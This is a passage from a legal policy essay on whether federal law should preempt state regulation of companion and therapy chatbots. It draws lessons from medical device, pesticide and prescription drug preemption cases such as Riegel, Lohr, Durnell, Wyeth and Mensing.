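Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempted with federal rules. It created a national aviation agency in 1958, after fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules. When it displaced state food labeling laws, it wrote tough national rules and let states enforce them but not change them. California set the first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, and manufacturers began asking for a national standard once New York and Pennsylvania were considering their own limits. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, but allowed California to seek a waiver.

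The federal standard that replaces a state law is sometimes weaker. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with what Fu and Phillips-Robins call a far weaker federal standard. They think Vermont's rule was a poor one, since experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk. Even so, if a federal law replaced a state's suicide protocol for chatbots, users' protection would depend on how strong the federal version was.

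*AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025), written for the Institute for Law and AI, argues that the 2025 moratorium was unprecedented because it would have removed a very broad category of state law and "replaced it with nothing." The medical device statute also preempts broadly, but it comes with an elaborate system of federal regulation. Bullock argues that broad preemption has come with federal regulation because nobody can divide authority over a technology before seeing what it does. Electricity, for example, reached American homes in the 1880s. Cities regulated it first, then states from 1907, and Congress began regulating interstate wholesale sales only in 1935. If Congress had banned state electricity laws in the early years, federal officials would have had to license electricians.

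Bullock concedes two counterexamples: the Airline Deregulation Act and the Internet Tax Freedom Act, the 1998 law that Thierer favors as a precedent. Neither replaced state rules with new federal ones, but both were narrow. The airline act left alone state laws on matters such as damaged luggage and airport zoning, and Congress passed it after decades of regulating airlines.

Bullock lists the internet among the technologies for which preemption followed a federal decision about how to regulate. Section 230, the liability shield for websites, fits that pattern only if a decision to leave websites mostly alone counts. Congress passed it in 1996, when the commercial web was young, and did not create an agency to police the sites it protected. The law is still narrower than the moratorium because it covers only other people's content. A federal court in California has let claims over missing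 parental controls proceed against social media companies.

States have also done this to their own cities. *Legal Preemption and the Prevention of Chronic Conditions* (2016) reports that several states banned local rules on the toys that restaurants give away with children's meals, without setting a state rule in their place. This is weak evidence about Congress, but it shows that legislatures can preempt a rule simply to get rid of it.

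Congress has therefore *seldom* preempted broadly without a replacement, as claimed. That is a strong argument against another moratorium, but a weaker one against a statute that preempts only therapy chatbot laws, which could be as narrow as the airline act. Bullock is fairly open to preemption of this kind. He discusses a plan by the policy analyst Dean Ball in which Congress would set transparency rules for AI developers and, for three years, preempt state laws in four areas, including disclosure mandates and "mental health." Bullock finds the mental health category much too broad but says the plan strikes roughly the right balance. This is hard to reconcile with his own advice that preemption should match the scope of the new federal policy, because a report on how a company tests its models does not replace a rule about who may offer therapy.

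### Conflicting duties, inactive states and technical skill

A federal floor would leave many differences between states in place. Aldhalimi notes that a company would have to change a therapeutic chatbot built for Utah before offering it in Nevada, and a floor would not change that if Nevada kept its ban. The company could obey both laws by staying out of Nevada, but Nevadans would lose the product. Thomason and colleagues could fairly object that this is the patchwork they want to end.

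Psychologists would have less room to adjust. By 2026, 46 jurisdictions had enacted PSYPACT, an agreement that lets licensed psychologists treat patients in other participating states, mostly by video or phone. Illinois and Nevada both participate but have different rules on AI. Aldhalimi describes the burden these differences put on clinicians but would leave licensing to the states, so the proposed floor would not remove that burden.

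The food labeling law suggests a partial solution. Congress could make a few details uniform, such as the definition of a companion chatbot and the wording of AI notices, and let state attorneys general enforce them. States could still add stricter duties on other matters. Companies would have fewer definitions to argue about, though therapy rules would still vary by state.

Leaving states free to act also does nothing for people whose legislatures do not act. California alone accounted for nearly 20 of the bills that Shumate and colleagues found, while some states had none. A company may choose to extend one state's protections to everybody, but users in inactive states cannot require it to. Tort law exists in every state, but a lawsuit usually comes after the injury. These gaps are a good reason for Congress to set a floor, but a poor reason to preempt the states that have acted, since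 doing so would not help people elsewhere.

Doubts about states' technical skill are more serious for some rules than for others. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest that most states could not regulate nuclear power, for which a federal agency keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant. An investigator with a phone can check whether a chatbot gives its three-hour reminder. But to prove that a chatbot uses excessive praise to keep a teenager attached, a state might need to test hundreds of long conversations and examine how the company trained the model, which few licensing boards could do.

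Federal officials might not be able to do it either. In 2025 the main federal center for testing AI models was responsible for evaluating national security risks, and Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the government was far from matching Britain's technical capacity. They also warn that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck, a common complaint about the FDA. States can get some of the missing expertise from independent audits like those California now requires for child safety. In their September letter, the attorneys general suggested that federal experts oversee safety testing and that states help enforce the resulting rules while keeping their own.

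## Medical devices: what happened to injured patients' claims

Medical device law has limited state requirements for 50 years, and its history offers some evidence of what a federal ceiling might do to people hurt by a chatbot. Applying the same clause of a 1976 statute, the Supreme Court let one patient sue the manufacturer Medtronic over a pacemaker part that the FDA had barely examined, but stopped another from suing it over a heart catheter that the FDA had studied and approved.

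### How the 1976 clause came about

For decades the FDA could act against a dangerous device only after it was on sale, and it often had to persuade a court that the device was legally a drug. Thomason and colleagues cite Ruth Drown's "Radio Therapeutic Instrument," a quack machine of the 1940s and 1950s. One woman relied on it for years while her breast cancer spread. Congress considered requiring approval of devices in the early 1960s but dropped the idea when the thalidomide tragedy in Europe turned its attention back to drugs.

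The Dalkon Shield made it difficult to delay regulating medical devices any further. About 2.2 million American women used this intrauterine contraceptive between 1970 and 1974, and it caused infections, unintended pregnancies and some deaths. By early 1976, injured women had filed more than 500 lawsuits seeking over $400 million, according to a House report quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). The number of claims eventually passed 200,000. The manufacturer went bankrupt, and Thomason and colleagues report that most victims received only about $750 to $2,000. This is good evidence that suing after an injury was a poor substitute for checking the product before sale, but much weaker evidence that women would have been better off without the right to sue.

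President Nixon had meanwhile endorsed a full study of device safety. The resulting Cooper Committee, chaired by Theodore Cooper of the National Institutes of Health, found that devices had caused more than 10,000 injuries and 751 deaths over ten years, according to Thomason and colleagues. A 1975 Senate report gives 731 deaths for what appears to be the same set of cases. Heart valves accounted for 512 of those deaths. Intrauterine devices accounted for only ten deaths but 8,000 injuries, so a regulator who looked only at deaths would have missed most of the harm.

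The committee recommended sorting devices by risk. The FDA started doing so before Congress acted, and its inventory listed about 8,000 devices from 1,100 manufacturers. Some states also acted before Congress did. In 1970, California began requiring approval of new devices before sale, and by 1976 there were 13 state statutes on medical devices.

Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which gave the FDA power to review devices before sale. The law's preemption clause bars states from having any requirement for a device "which is different from, or in addition to, any requirement applicable" to it under the federal statute. The clause applies only if the state requirement also concerns safety, effectiveness or some other matter that the federal requirement covers.

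Thomason and colleagues present this clause as a remedy for state rules that confused doctors and burdened manufacturers. Congress seems to have been less hostile to state regulation than their account suggests, since it let the FDA exempt stricter state rules from preemption, and the House report named California's approval law as a good candidate. In practice the exemption did little. All 22 exemptions in the FDA's regulations in 1995 concerned the sale of hearing aids, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). Congress could put a similar exemption in an AI statute, but states would be unwise to rely on it.

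Nobody in Congress appears to have discussed using the clause to block injury lawsuits. In 1996, four justices searched the hearings, committee reports and debates and found no supporter of the law who had intended to abolish such suits. They wrote that if Congress had meant to do so, its silence was "spectacularly odd", since its members knew about the Dalkon Shield suits.

### Why Lora Lohr could sue over her pacemaker

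A high-risk device, such as a replacement heart valve, normally needs premarket approval, the FDA's full review of safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer submits its studies, design, manufacturing methods and proposed label, and the agency weighs the device's likely benefits against its risks. A manufacturer can avoid this review by obtaining 510(k) clearance, a lighter review in which the FDA decides whether the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Congress created this option so that makers of older devices would not have a monopoly while newcomers waited for approval.

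Premarket approval took the FDA an average of 1,200 hours per device in the 1980s, while a 510(k) review took 20, so most manufacturers chose the 510(k) route. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32.

Medtronic sought 510(k) clearance in October 1982 for a pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA cleared it the next month. Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with one of these leads in 1987. The pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She and her husband sued under Florida law, alleging that Medtronic had designed and made the device carelessly and had not warned that it tended to fail.

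Medtronic's broadest argument was that the 1976 clause eliminated all such lawsuits, because a tort duty is a state "requirement." Four justices called this implausible because the federal statute gave patients no right to compensation, so a law meant to protect them would have left most of them with no remedy. But the other five thought tort duties *could* be requirements. One of the five, Justice Stephen Breyer, still voted to let all of Lohr's claims continue, because he did not think the FDA had imposed any requirement that displaced them.

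The result therefore depended on what the FDA had required of this particular lead:

- **Design.** The FDA had compared the lead with older ones and had not determined whether either was safe. If the older lead was dangerous, the new one could be equally dangerous and still qualify. The agency's own letter to Medtronic warned that clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval."
- **Manufacturing and warnings.** The FDA did have rules on these subjects, but they applied to almost every device. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such general rules did not displace Florida's equally general duties to make products carefully and warn of their dangers.
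- **Violations of federal rules.** To the extent that Lohr accused Medtronic of breaking the FDA's own rules, Florida could award damages. A state that punishes a company for breaking a federal rule adds no new rule and gives the company another reason to obey.

The parallel claim in device law comes from this last point. Such a claim need not match federal law exactly. Florida might also require a patient to prove carelessness, for example, but that makes the state duty narrower than the federal one, so the company has no extra obligation. Even the justices who would have held more of Lohr's claims preempted accepted parallel claims, and they agreed that 510(k) clearance imposed no requirement on a device's design.

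### Why Charles Riegel could not sue over his catheter

Charles Riegel had a heart attack in 1996, and his doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen a blocked artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval in 1994. Its label said not to use it in arteries as calcified as Riegel's or to inflate it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife, Donna, sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, labeling and manufacture, but he died before the case ended.

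By a vote of 8 to 1, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1976 clause barred the claims. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion first considered whether federal law imposed requirements on the device, as *Lohr* had. Premarket approval applied to this catheter, and the FDA could grant it only after finding reasonable assurance that the catheter was safe and effective. Medtronic then had to make the catheter as approved, and could not change the design or label in ways that affected safety without the FDA's permission. These were federal requirements of a kind that had not applied to the pacemaker lead in *Lohr*.

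The Court then adopted the view five justices had taken in 1996. Unless a statute indicates otherwise, it said, "reference to a State's 'requirements' includes its common-law duties." A jury that found the catheter's design unsafe would therefore hold Medtronic to a standard different from the FDA's. Scalia thought juries were worse placed than regulators to set such standards, because a jury sees the person a device injured but not the patients it saved.

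That is a reasonable worry about a device the FDA has studied. A safer catheter might open arteries less well, and somebody has to weigh safety against effectiveness. But the argument assumes that an expert agency has already done this. If no agency has examined a chatbot, barring a jury from judging it leaves that decision to the company.

The Riegels also argued that New York's tort duties fell outside the preemption clause because they applied to all products. The Court disagreed because New York was still applying those duties to the catheter. An FDA regulation did exempt certain state requirements "of general applicability," such as electrical codes, but the Court declined to read it as preserving ordinary injury claims. Some federal AI proposals would exempt generally applicable laws from preemption, and courts would have to decide whether "laws" included tort duties. Under *Riegel*,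 a tort duty can be preempted even if it applies to all products. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming injury lawsuits in a savings clause.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought Congress had written the clause to control state approval systems like California's. She would have let companies defend themselves by showing an actual conflict between a patient's claim and the FDA's decision, or by presenting the approval to the jury as evidence of due care. She also quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who had written in 1997 that even thorough review could miss a device's dangers and that lawsuits gave patients a separate layer of protection. The agency had changed its position by the time of *Riegel* and supported Medtronic.

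Justice John Paul Stevens, who had written the main opinion in *Lohr*, largely agreed with Ginsburg about the history but voted with the majority. He wrote that the clause's words covered ground its authors had not envisioned. In 2009 members of Congress proposed the Medical Device Safety Act to restore the lawsuits, but it did not become law. Legislators who vote for an AI preemption clause expecting it to block only state statutes could have the same difficulty restoring lawsuits later.

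### What an injured patient can still plead

Premarket approval can bar patients' claims, including those for strict liability, implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing, labeling and sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. It bars these claims only to the extent that they would require something beyond the FDA's rules. A patient can still sue if the company broke those rules and the breach also violated a duty under state law.

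The clearest example is a catheter that left the factory with thinner walls than the FDA had approved. State law already requires manufacturers to make products carefully, and federal law required this one to match its specifications. Proving that a device didn't match can be hard, because the manufacturer usually holds the relevant factory records and a patient may have to describe the violation in some detail before a court orders the company to hand them over. The lower courts did not consider two of the Riegels' claims preempted, one for breach of an express promise and one for failing to follow federal manufacturing standards, but the Riegels lost both before trial.

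A patient cannot rely on federal law alone, however. In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients injured by bone screws in their spines sued a consultant who had helped the manufacturer get FDA clearance. They alleged that the consultant had deceived the agency about how surgeons would use the screws. The Supreme Court rejected the claims unanimously, though two justices gave different reasons. The majority said that policing fraud against a federal agency is a federal job and that the FDA already had ways to punish it. It added that if juries could punish it too, applicants might send the agency large amounts of unnecessary paperwork to protect themselves.

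*Buckman* was a conflict preemption case, so it did not depend on the express clause in the 1976 statute. It applies even to devices with 510(k) clearance, which *Lohr* otherwise leaves open to lawsuits. Patients suing over devices with premarket approval face both limits. They must show that the company violated a federal requirement, but their claim must rest on a duty that state law recognizes independently. In 2010, a federal appeals court called this a "narrow gap" in a case about Medtronic's defibrillator leads. Courts have since disagreed about how narrow it is. Some allow claims that a manufacturer failed to report injuries to the FDA, because they consider such reporting part of a state duty to warn. Others reject these claims as private attempts to enforce federal law.

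| Claim | Device with 510(k) clearance | Device with premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| The design was unsafe, though the company followed FDA rules | Usually allowed | Barred |
| The label needed a warning the FDA had not required | Usually allowed | Barred |
| The company departed from federal manufacturing rules | Allowed if state law has a matching duty | Allowed if state law has a matching duty |
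| The company failed to report injuries to the FDA | Courts disagree | Courts disagree |
| The company deceived the FDA | Barred by *Buckman* | Barred by *Buckman* |
| The doctor used the device carelessly | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row could have mattered to Riegel, because his doctor had exceeded the pressure limit on the label. It would be less useful to most people hurt by a chatbot, who typically use it without a clinician and so would often have nobody else to sue if the claim against the company failed.

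### What companies and doctors did afterward

*Riegel* suddenly removed much of the liability for one group of products, creating something close to a natural experiment. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) examined whether manufacturers took advantage of this. It found that approvals grew more in high-risk product categories than in low-risk ones after 2008. This is the pattern we would expect if liability had been holding back risky products, because the ruling removed more liability in the high-risk categories.

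Comparing the two groups helps rule out causes that would affect both, such as a faster FDA or the recession that began around the same time, but not causes limited to high-risk products, such as a burst of new heart technology. The result is good evidence that companies consider liability when they decide what to sell, but it does not show that they sold worse products. Fear of lawsuits might have kept some valuable but risky devices off the market, which is roughly what Scalia suggested Congress had been worried about. Companies might also have brought out devices they would previously have considered too dangerous. Approvals would rise in either case, so telling the two apart would require data on injuries and on how much patients benefited.

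Gentry and McMichael also found that doctors changed how they treated patients with devices, which they consider consistent with *Riegel* having shifted liability from manufacturers to physicians. Shifting legal risk to doctors could improve safety if they choose devices more carefully, but a doctor has far less control over a catheter's design than its manufacturer does. With companion chatbots, the risk would probably fall on users and their families instead.

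If companies changed their behavior when *Riegel* removed the threat of injury lawsuits, they had been taking that threat into account beforehand. The finding therefore weakens a common defense of preemption, that these lawsuits come too late to have much influence on companies.

### From catheters to Roundup

For 18 years, *Riegel* was mainly a case about medical devices. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court relied on it in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* to overturn the award over Roundup's missing cancer warning. The pesticide and device preemption clauses are nearly identical, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for seven justices, called *Riegel* "dispositive."

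Before the EPA approves a label, it must decide that the label contains the warnings needed to protect health. The manufacturer must then use that label and generally needs permission to add a safety warning. Missouri's duty to warn of cancer therefore added to the federal requirement, as New York's duties had in the catheter case.

An earlier pesticide case, *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), suggests a limit to this reasoning. The Supreme Court did not bar claims by farmers who said a weedkiller had damaged their crops. In *Durnell*, Kavanaugh explained the difference by noting that the EPA reviews whether a label covers safety but had not reviewed whether the farmers' product worked. On that explanation, approval blocks only claims about subjects the agency considered.

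Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. In her view, the relevant federal requirement was the statute's continuing ban on selling a pesticide without adequate warnings, and the duty under Missouri law matched it. Under the statute, registering a pesticide is no defense to a charge of violating that ban. Against the majority, she noted that the EPA approved a Roundup label in 1999 and then penalized Monsanto because the label did not warn that the product could leak onto users. She also pointed out that, at least six times, the EPA had let manufacturers add state cancer warnings to other pesticides without prior approval.

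The leak case is strong evidence that an approved label can still break federal law. The majority answered that the clause about registration concerns only enforcement by the EPA, and that the government had told the Court it does not bring enforcement cases against companies using approved labels. Both sides have a plausible reading of a badly organized statute. The majority and the dissent each included liberals and conservatives, so replacing one or two justices seems unlikely to reverse the result.

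In *Durnell*, the Court also gave a broad answer to a question that Ginsburg thought *Riegel* had left open, about what happens when evidence of danger appears only after approval. Durnell argued that lawsuits were needed because regulators can lag behind the science. The Court replied that the EPA has its own ways of learning about new dangers. Manufacturers must report them, the agency must formally review each pesticide every 15 years, and anyone can petition it to act. An approved label therefore remains a federal requirement until the EPA changes it, even if the evidence has changed.

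The ruling soon led the U.S. Supreme Court to cancel another Missouri judgment over Roundup and tell the state court to reconsider it, in *Monsanto Company v. Daniel Anderson, et al* (2026). In *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, Hjelmaas expects companies to invoke the earlier ruling wherever a federal statute has a similar approval process and a similar clause.

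### What a copied clause would do to chatbot lawsuits

Suppose Congress put the device clause in an AI statute and set up an agency to approve therapy chatbots. The agency studies how one chatbot responds to suicidal messages, approves its crisis protocol and requires the company to use it. A family then sues because the protocol did not alert a parent. *Durnell* would probably block the claim, since the agency had decided what the protocol must contain. If the company had switched the protocol off to keep users talking, the family could bring a parallel claim.

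A claim that the chatbot had fed a user's delusions for months is harder. If the agency had approved only the crisis protocol, the family could argue, under *Durnell*'s reading of *Bates*, that the agency had never reviewed how the chatbot handled delusions. If the agency had approved the whole chatbot as reasonably safe, the company would have the better argument under *Riegel*. Congress could therefore protect much of tort law by limiting each approval to specific questions, or by preempting only claims about dangers the agency has studied.

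The exact wording of an AI statute would matter as well. The pesticide clause covers only "labeling or packaging," and the statute separately lets states regulate a pesticide's sale and use. Missouri could therefore ban Roundup, even though a Missouri jury cannot require a cancer warning. An AI statute that copied both provisions might let Illinois keep its ban on AI therapy but stop states from requiring their own notices. The device clause covers safety and effectiveness in general, so a similar AI clause would reach much more of what a chatbot does. Thomason and colleagues note that the device clause does not explicitly mention tort law, but after *Riegel* and *Durnell*, Congress should assume that "requirements" includes it.

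A light federal law would give companies a weaker defense, even with the same preemption wording. If it only required all AI developers to manage risks responsibly, that duty would resemble the general manufacturing rules in *Lohr*. If it let a company register a chatbot by showing that it was similar to existing ones, the process would resemble 510(k) clearance. In either case, injured users could probably still sue.

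Under the device statute, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Lohr*, most preemption occurs only once the FDA has issued a relevant requirement. The 2025 moratorium, by contrast, would have blocked state AI laws from the day it took effect, whether or not any federal requirement existed. Congress can preempt state law without waiting for an agency to act, as it did in the federal cigarette statute, which barred further state requirements on advertising and promotion based on smoking and health. But that statute also specified the warning that smokers would see. The moratorium had no accompanying federal standard, so its supporters could not rely on the main justification for *Riegel*, that experts had already weighed the product's risks and benefits.

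It would also be hard in practice to give chatbots the protection that Medtronic's catheter received in *Riegel*, where the Supreme Court emphasized that the company had to keep selling the device as approved. Sharkey argues that because some AI products change with use, the FDA should focus less on approval before sale and more on monitoring afterward. That shift would weaken the comparison with *Riegel*, because an agency that lets a company keep changing its model has not required any particular design. A company that wanted immunity for its chatbot's design might have to ask permission before each significant update.

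## Prescription drugs: why brand-name and generic makers are treated differently

Before a company can sell a new prescription drug, the FDA must find it safe and effective, much as it did with Medtronic's catheter. But patients can usually still sue over an approved drug's warnings. The 1976 preemption clause covers only devices, and Congress has never written one for prescription drugs. When Congress expanded the FDA's powers over drugs in 1962, it added a savings clause under which the new provisions override state law only if there is a "direct and positive conflict" between them.

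Courts therefore ask mainly whether the manufacturer could have obeyed both federal and state law. A brand-name maker usually could, because it is allowed to strengthen its own warnings, but a generic maker usually could not, because it must copy the brand's label. As a result, a patient's right to sue can depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name or the generic version.

(For over-the-counter medicines and cosmetics, Congress preempted some state requirements in 1997 but expressly preserved product liability suits. That should protect most injury claims over those products from the reasoning in *Durnell*, although the law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to spread to them.)

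### The warning Wyeth could have added

Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, Wyeth's antinausea drug, straight into her vein, a method called "IV push." The drug reached an artery, where it causes irreversible gangrene. Doctors amputated Levine's right hand and then her forearm.

Phenergan's label warned about gangrene but did not specifically warn against IV push. Clinicians could almost eliminate the danger by using an IV drip instead. Levine settled with the clinic and the assistant, then sued Wyeth under Vermont law. A jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to account for the settlement.

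In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, 6–3, Wyeth's argument that it could not have changed a label the FDA had approved. Manufacturers generally need permission to change a drug label, but an FDA regulation lets them add or strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterward. Wyeth had good reason to strengthen its warning, since at least 20 similar amputations had occurred and the company had known of the first since 1967.

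Wyeth's best evidence was its long correspondence with the FDA. Wyeth proposed different wording on the danger to arteries in 1988, and in 1996 the agency told it to keep the existing text. But the Vermont courts found that the 1988 wording was no stronger than the old one, and the trial court found that neither Wyeth nor the FDA had given IV push more than passing attention. The justices required "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning before they would treat adding one as impossible.

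The majority also had a practical reason for keeping these lawsuits, much like Sharkey's. The FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and the Court said lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards" and encourage companies to disclose risks promptly. Because Wyeth already knew about the amputations, Levine's case is a better example of a lawsuit penalizing a company for failing to act on what it knew than of one uncovering an unknown hazard.

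### Proving that the FDA would have refused

The phrase "clear evidence" left lower courts unsure what a manufacturer had to prove. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), a case involving more than 500 people who had taken the osteoporosis drug Fosamax and suffered a rare kind of thighbone fracture.

In 2008 Merck asked the FDA for permission to add information about fractures to two parts of the label. The agency accepted a brief mention in the list of side effects but rejected a longer passage about "stress fractures," saying these might not be clearly related to the thighbone fractures that doctors were reporting. It invited Merck to correct and resubmit the application. Merck withdrew it instead, and the label carried no warning about "atypical femoral fractures" until the FDA ordered one in 2011.

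Merck argued that the 2008 rejection showed the FDA would have refused any adequate warning. The justices set a stricter test, requiring a manufacturer to show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning state law required, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve that warning. A judge decides whether the company has met the test, and only agency actions within the authority Congress granted count.

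The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Merck had met the test. Justice Samuel Alito and two colleagues thought the company had a strong case because the FDA had studied the fracture issue for years and had its own duty to require label changes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Decides Prescription Drug Preemption Case in Favor of Drug Manufacturer*. But the 2008 letter can also be read as an objection to Merck's wording. The FDA's later explanation supports that reading, because when the agency again rejected "stress fracture" before the 2011 change, it said most practitioners would take the term to mean a minor injury. Companies have good reason under the test to be candid with the agency, since an FDA refusal based on incomplete information will not protect them.

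### Two patients with the same drug and the same label

Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy were prescribed Reglan, a brand-name drug for digestive problems, in 2001 and 2002, but their pharmacists gave them the generic version, metoclopramide. After taking it for several years, both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. Studies have found the disorder in up to 29% of patients who take the drug for that long.

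The label had mentioned the disorder since 1985, and the drug's package insert did not recommend treatment beyond 12 weeks. Mensing and Demahy argued that this wording greatly understated the risk. In 2009, after both had taken the drug, the FDA required a boxed warning, the agency's strongest kind.

A 1984 law lets generic manufacturers skip the expensive clinical trials behind the original drug. In return, they must show that their product is equivalent and carries the same safety label. The FDA reads the law to require matching labels for as long as the generic is on sale. A generic maker therefore cannot add a warning on its own, as Wyeth could, or send doctors a letter containing substantial new warnings.

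In *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal law blocked the women's claims. The test was whether a company could "independently do under federal law what state law requires of it."

Mensing and Demahy replied that the manufacturers could at least have asked the FDA to strengthen the label for both versions. The majority called this "a fair argument" but rejected it because success would have depended on decisions by the FDA and the brand's maker. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that even a brand-name company eventually needs the FDA to accept its new warning. She would have made generic manufacturers prove that the FDA would have refused a stronger label. Her approach gives companies the better incentive, since a generic maker that suspects a danger would have to raise it with the FDA before claiming that a warning was impossible. The majority's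 rule protects a generic maker from these suits even if it never asks for a stronger label, although the maker must still report serious side effects.

If Mensing's pharmacist had filled her prescription with Reglan, the brand-name drug, she would have taken the same active ingredient under the same warnings and could have developed the same disorder. But she could have sued Reglan's maker, and might have won unless the company proved that the FDA would have refused a stronger warning. Because she took a generic, she could not bring that claim against the company that made her pills. The majority conceded that the difference "makes little sense" from her perspective, but said only Congress or the FDA could change the rules behind it.

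Patients often have little say in which version they receive. Every state has a law on substituting generics, and some require pharmacists to make the switch in certain circumstances. By 2009 generics made up 75% of prescriptions dispensed, so the ruling barred failure-to-warn claims against the manufacturer for most prescriptions.

One exception applies when a brand-name company strengthens its label and a generic maker is slow to copy the change. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Developments in Federal Preemption After Pliva v. Mensing* (2012) notes that a patient may then be able to sue the generic maker, if the patient can show that the delay caused the injury. Other patients have sued the brand-name maker under a theory called "innovator liability," which Winston & Strawn's *Pharmaceutical Warnings* traces to the generic drug rulings. The best argument for holding the brand-name maker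 responsible is that it controls the warning on both versions, but it would then have to pay for injuries from pills that a competitor made and sold.

The case may also have weakened the presumption against preemption. Four justices wrote that courts should not strain to reconcile federal law with conflicting state law, but Justice Anthony Kennedy, the fifth vote, did not join that part of the opinion, so it did not become a holding. Wolfman and Feldman's *PLIVA v. Mensing and Its Implications* discusses whether the presumption retains its force after the decision.

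### A drug that nobody could redesign

Karen Bartlett's doctor prescribed Clinoril for shoulder pain in December 2004, and her pharmacist dispensed generic sulindac made by Mutual Pharmaceutical. A rare reaction burned off about 60% of her skin or turned it into open wounds. She spent months in a medically induced coma, had 12 eye surgeries and is now nearly blind.

The trial court dismissed Bartlett's claim about inadequate warnings because her doctor admitted he had not read the label or the package insert. She went to trial on the claim that sulindac's design was unreasonably dangerous, and a New Hampshire jury awarded her more than $21 million.

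The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that award in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013), again by five votes to four. Under New Hampshire law, a company could make a dangerous product acceptable by improving either its design or its warnings. Mutual could not change the design, because it had to copy Clinoril's active ingredient and because sulindac is a single molecule that no one could redesign. Its only other option was to improve the warning, which it had no power to change.

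The lower court had said that Mutual could obey both laws by no longer selling sulindac. The majority replied that this reasoning would destroy the impossibility defense in almost every case. For example, the grower in the Court's standard avocado hypothetical could always stop selling avocados. Sotomayor answered that New Hampshire had only made Mutual choose between paying the people its drug injured and leaving the market, and had not ordered it to change anything.

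The majority was probably right that a defense would be of little use if it failed whenever a company could close its business. But under the majority's reasoning, Mutual avoided liability partly because nobody could make sulindac safer. That is an odd result, since Bartlett's experts had testified that the drug carried a higher risk of these skin reactions than similar pain relievers and had no apparent advantage over them. The Court did leave open claims based on important new evidence, unavailable to the FDA, that a drug is too dangerous to sell at all.

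Brand-name manufacturers also need permission for major changes to a drug's formula. The sharp contrast between brand-name and generic manufacturers therefore applies to warnings. A patient who took Clinoril, a brand-name drug, might also have had trouble with a claim that the manufacturer should have used a different formula.

### The FDA's changing position

For years the FDA treated its labeling rules as minimum standards. In 2000 it proposed a new labeling rule and said the rule would not preempt state law. But in the introduction to the final version in 2006, it declared that federal labeling law set both minimum and maximum standards, and that failure-to-warn suits threatened the agency's role. The FDA had given states no chance to comment on this reversal. A House committee's staff later reported that the FDA's lawyers had ignored warnings from agency scientists, who thought the statement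 overestimated how well drug approval kept labels up to date.

Wyeth relied heavily on the 2006 statement, but the U.S. Supreme Court refused to defer to it. Congress had not authorized the FDA to preempt state drug law directly, so the statement deserved weight only to the extent that it was well reasoned and consistent. The Court contrasted it with a formal regulation, which has the force of law and can override a conflicting state duty. The FTC policy statement that President Trump requested in his December 2025 order could have the same weakness if it merely declares that state AI laws are preempted.

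The federal government supported the manufacturer Wyeth against Levine, then the patients Mensing and Demahy against the generic manufacturers, then the generic manufacturer Mutual against Bartlett. Justice Stephen Breyer cited these changes of position in *Bartlett* when he declined to give the FDA's view special weight.

The FDA also tried to reduce preemption. In August 2011 the consumer group Public Citizen asked it to let generic makers update their labels as brand-name companies can. In November 2013 the agency proposed a rule that would have let them do so temporarily when they learned of new risks, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The rule would probably have made many lawsuits possible again, because a generic maker that could strengthen its own label could no longer claim that doing so was impossible. But the FDA eventually abandoned the proposal.

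### Whether the rulings made drugs less safe

Sotomayor feared that dangers would go unnoticed once a brand-name drug left the market, because no remaining manufacturer would face failure-to-warn suits. Zieve, testifying for Public Citizen, cited a 2012 study by the generic industry's trade association which found that 45% of generics sold, or about 2,000 products, had no brand-name version on the market. RAPS notes that when the original maker has gone out of business, its label can stop being updated while generic companies still have to copy it.

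The FDA told the Supreme Court in *Mensing* that genuinely new information about drugs in long use is infrequent. Such information can still matter. Metoclopramide, for example, received its boxed warning 24 years after generics appeared. Public Citizen also cites a study in which only half of newly discovered serious drug reactions had appeared in a standard physicians' reference within seven years of the drug's approval.

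These figures show how a safety gap could arise, but they do not measure whether warnings came later or more patients were harmed after 2011. A loss of safety is therefore a plausible prediction, although the loss of compensation is certain. A useful study would compare how quickly labels changed before and after the ruling, both for drugs that had lost their brand-name version and for drugs that still had one.

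### Who can change a chatbot

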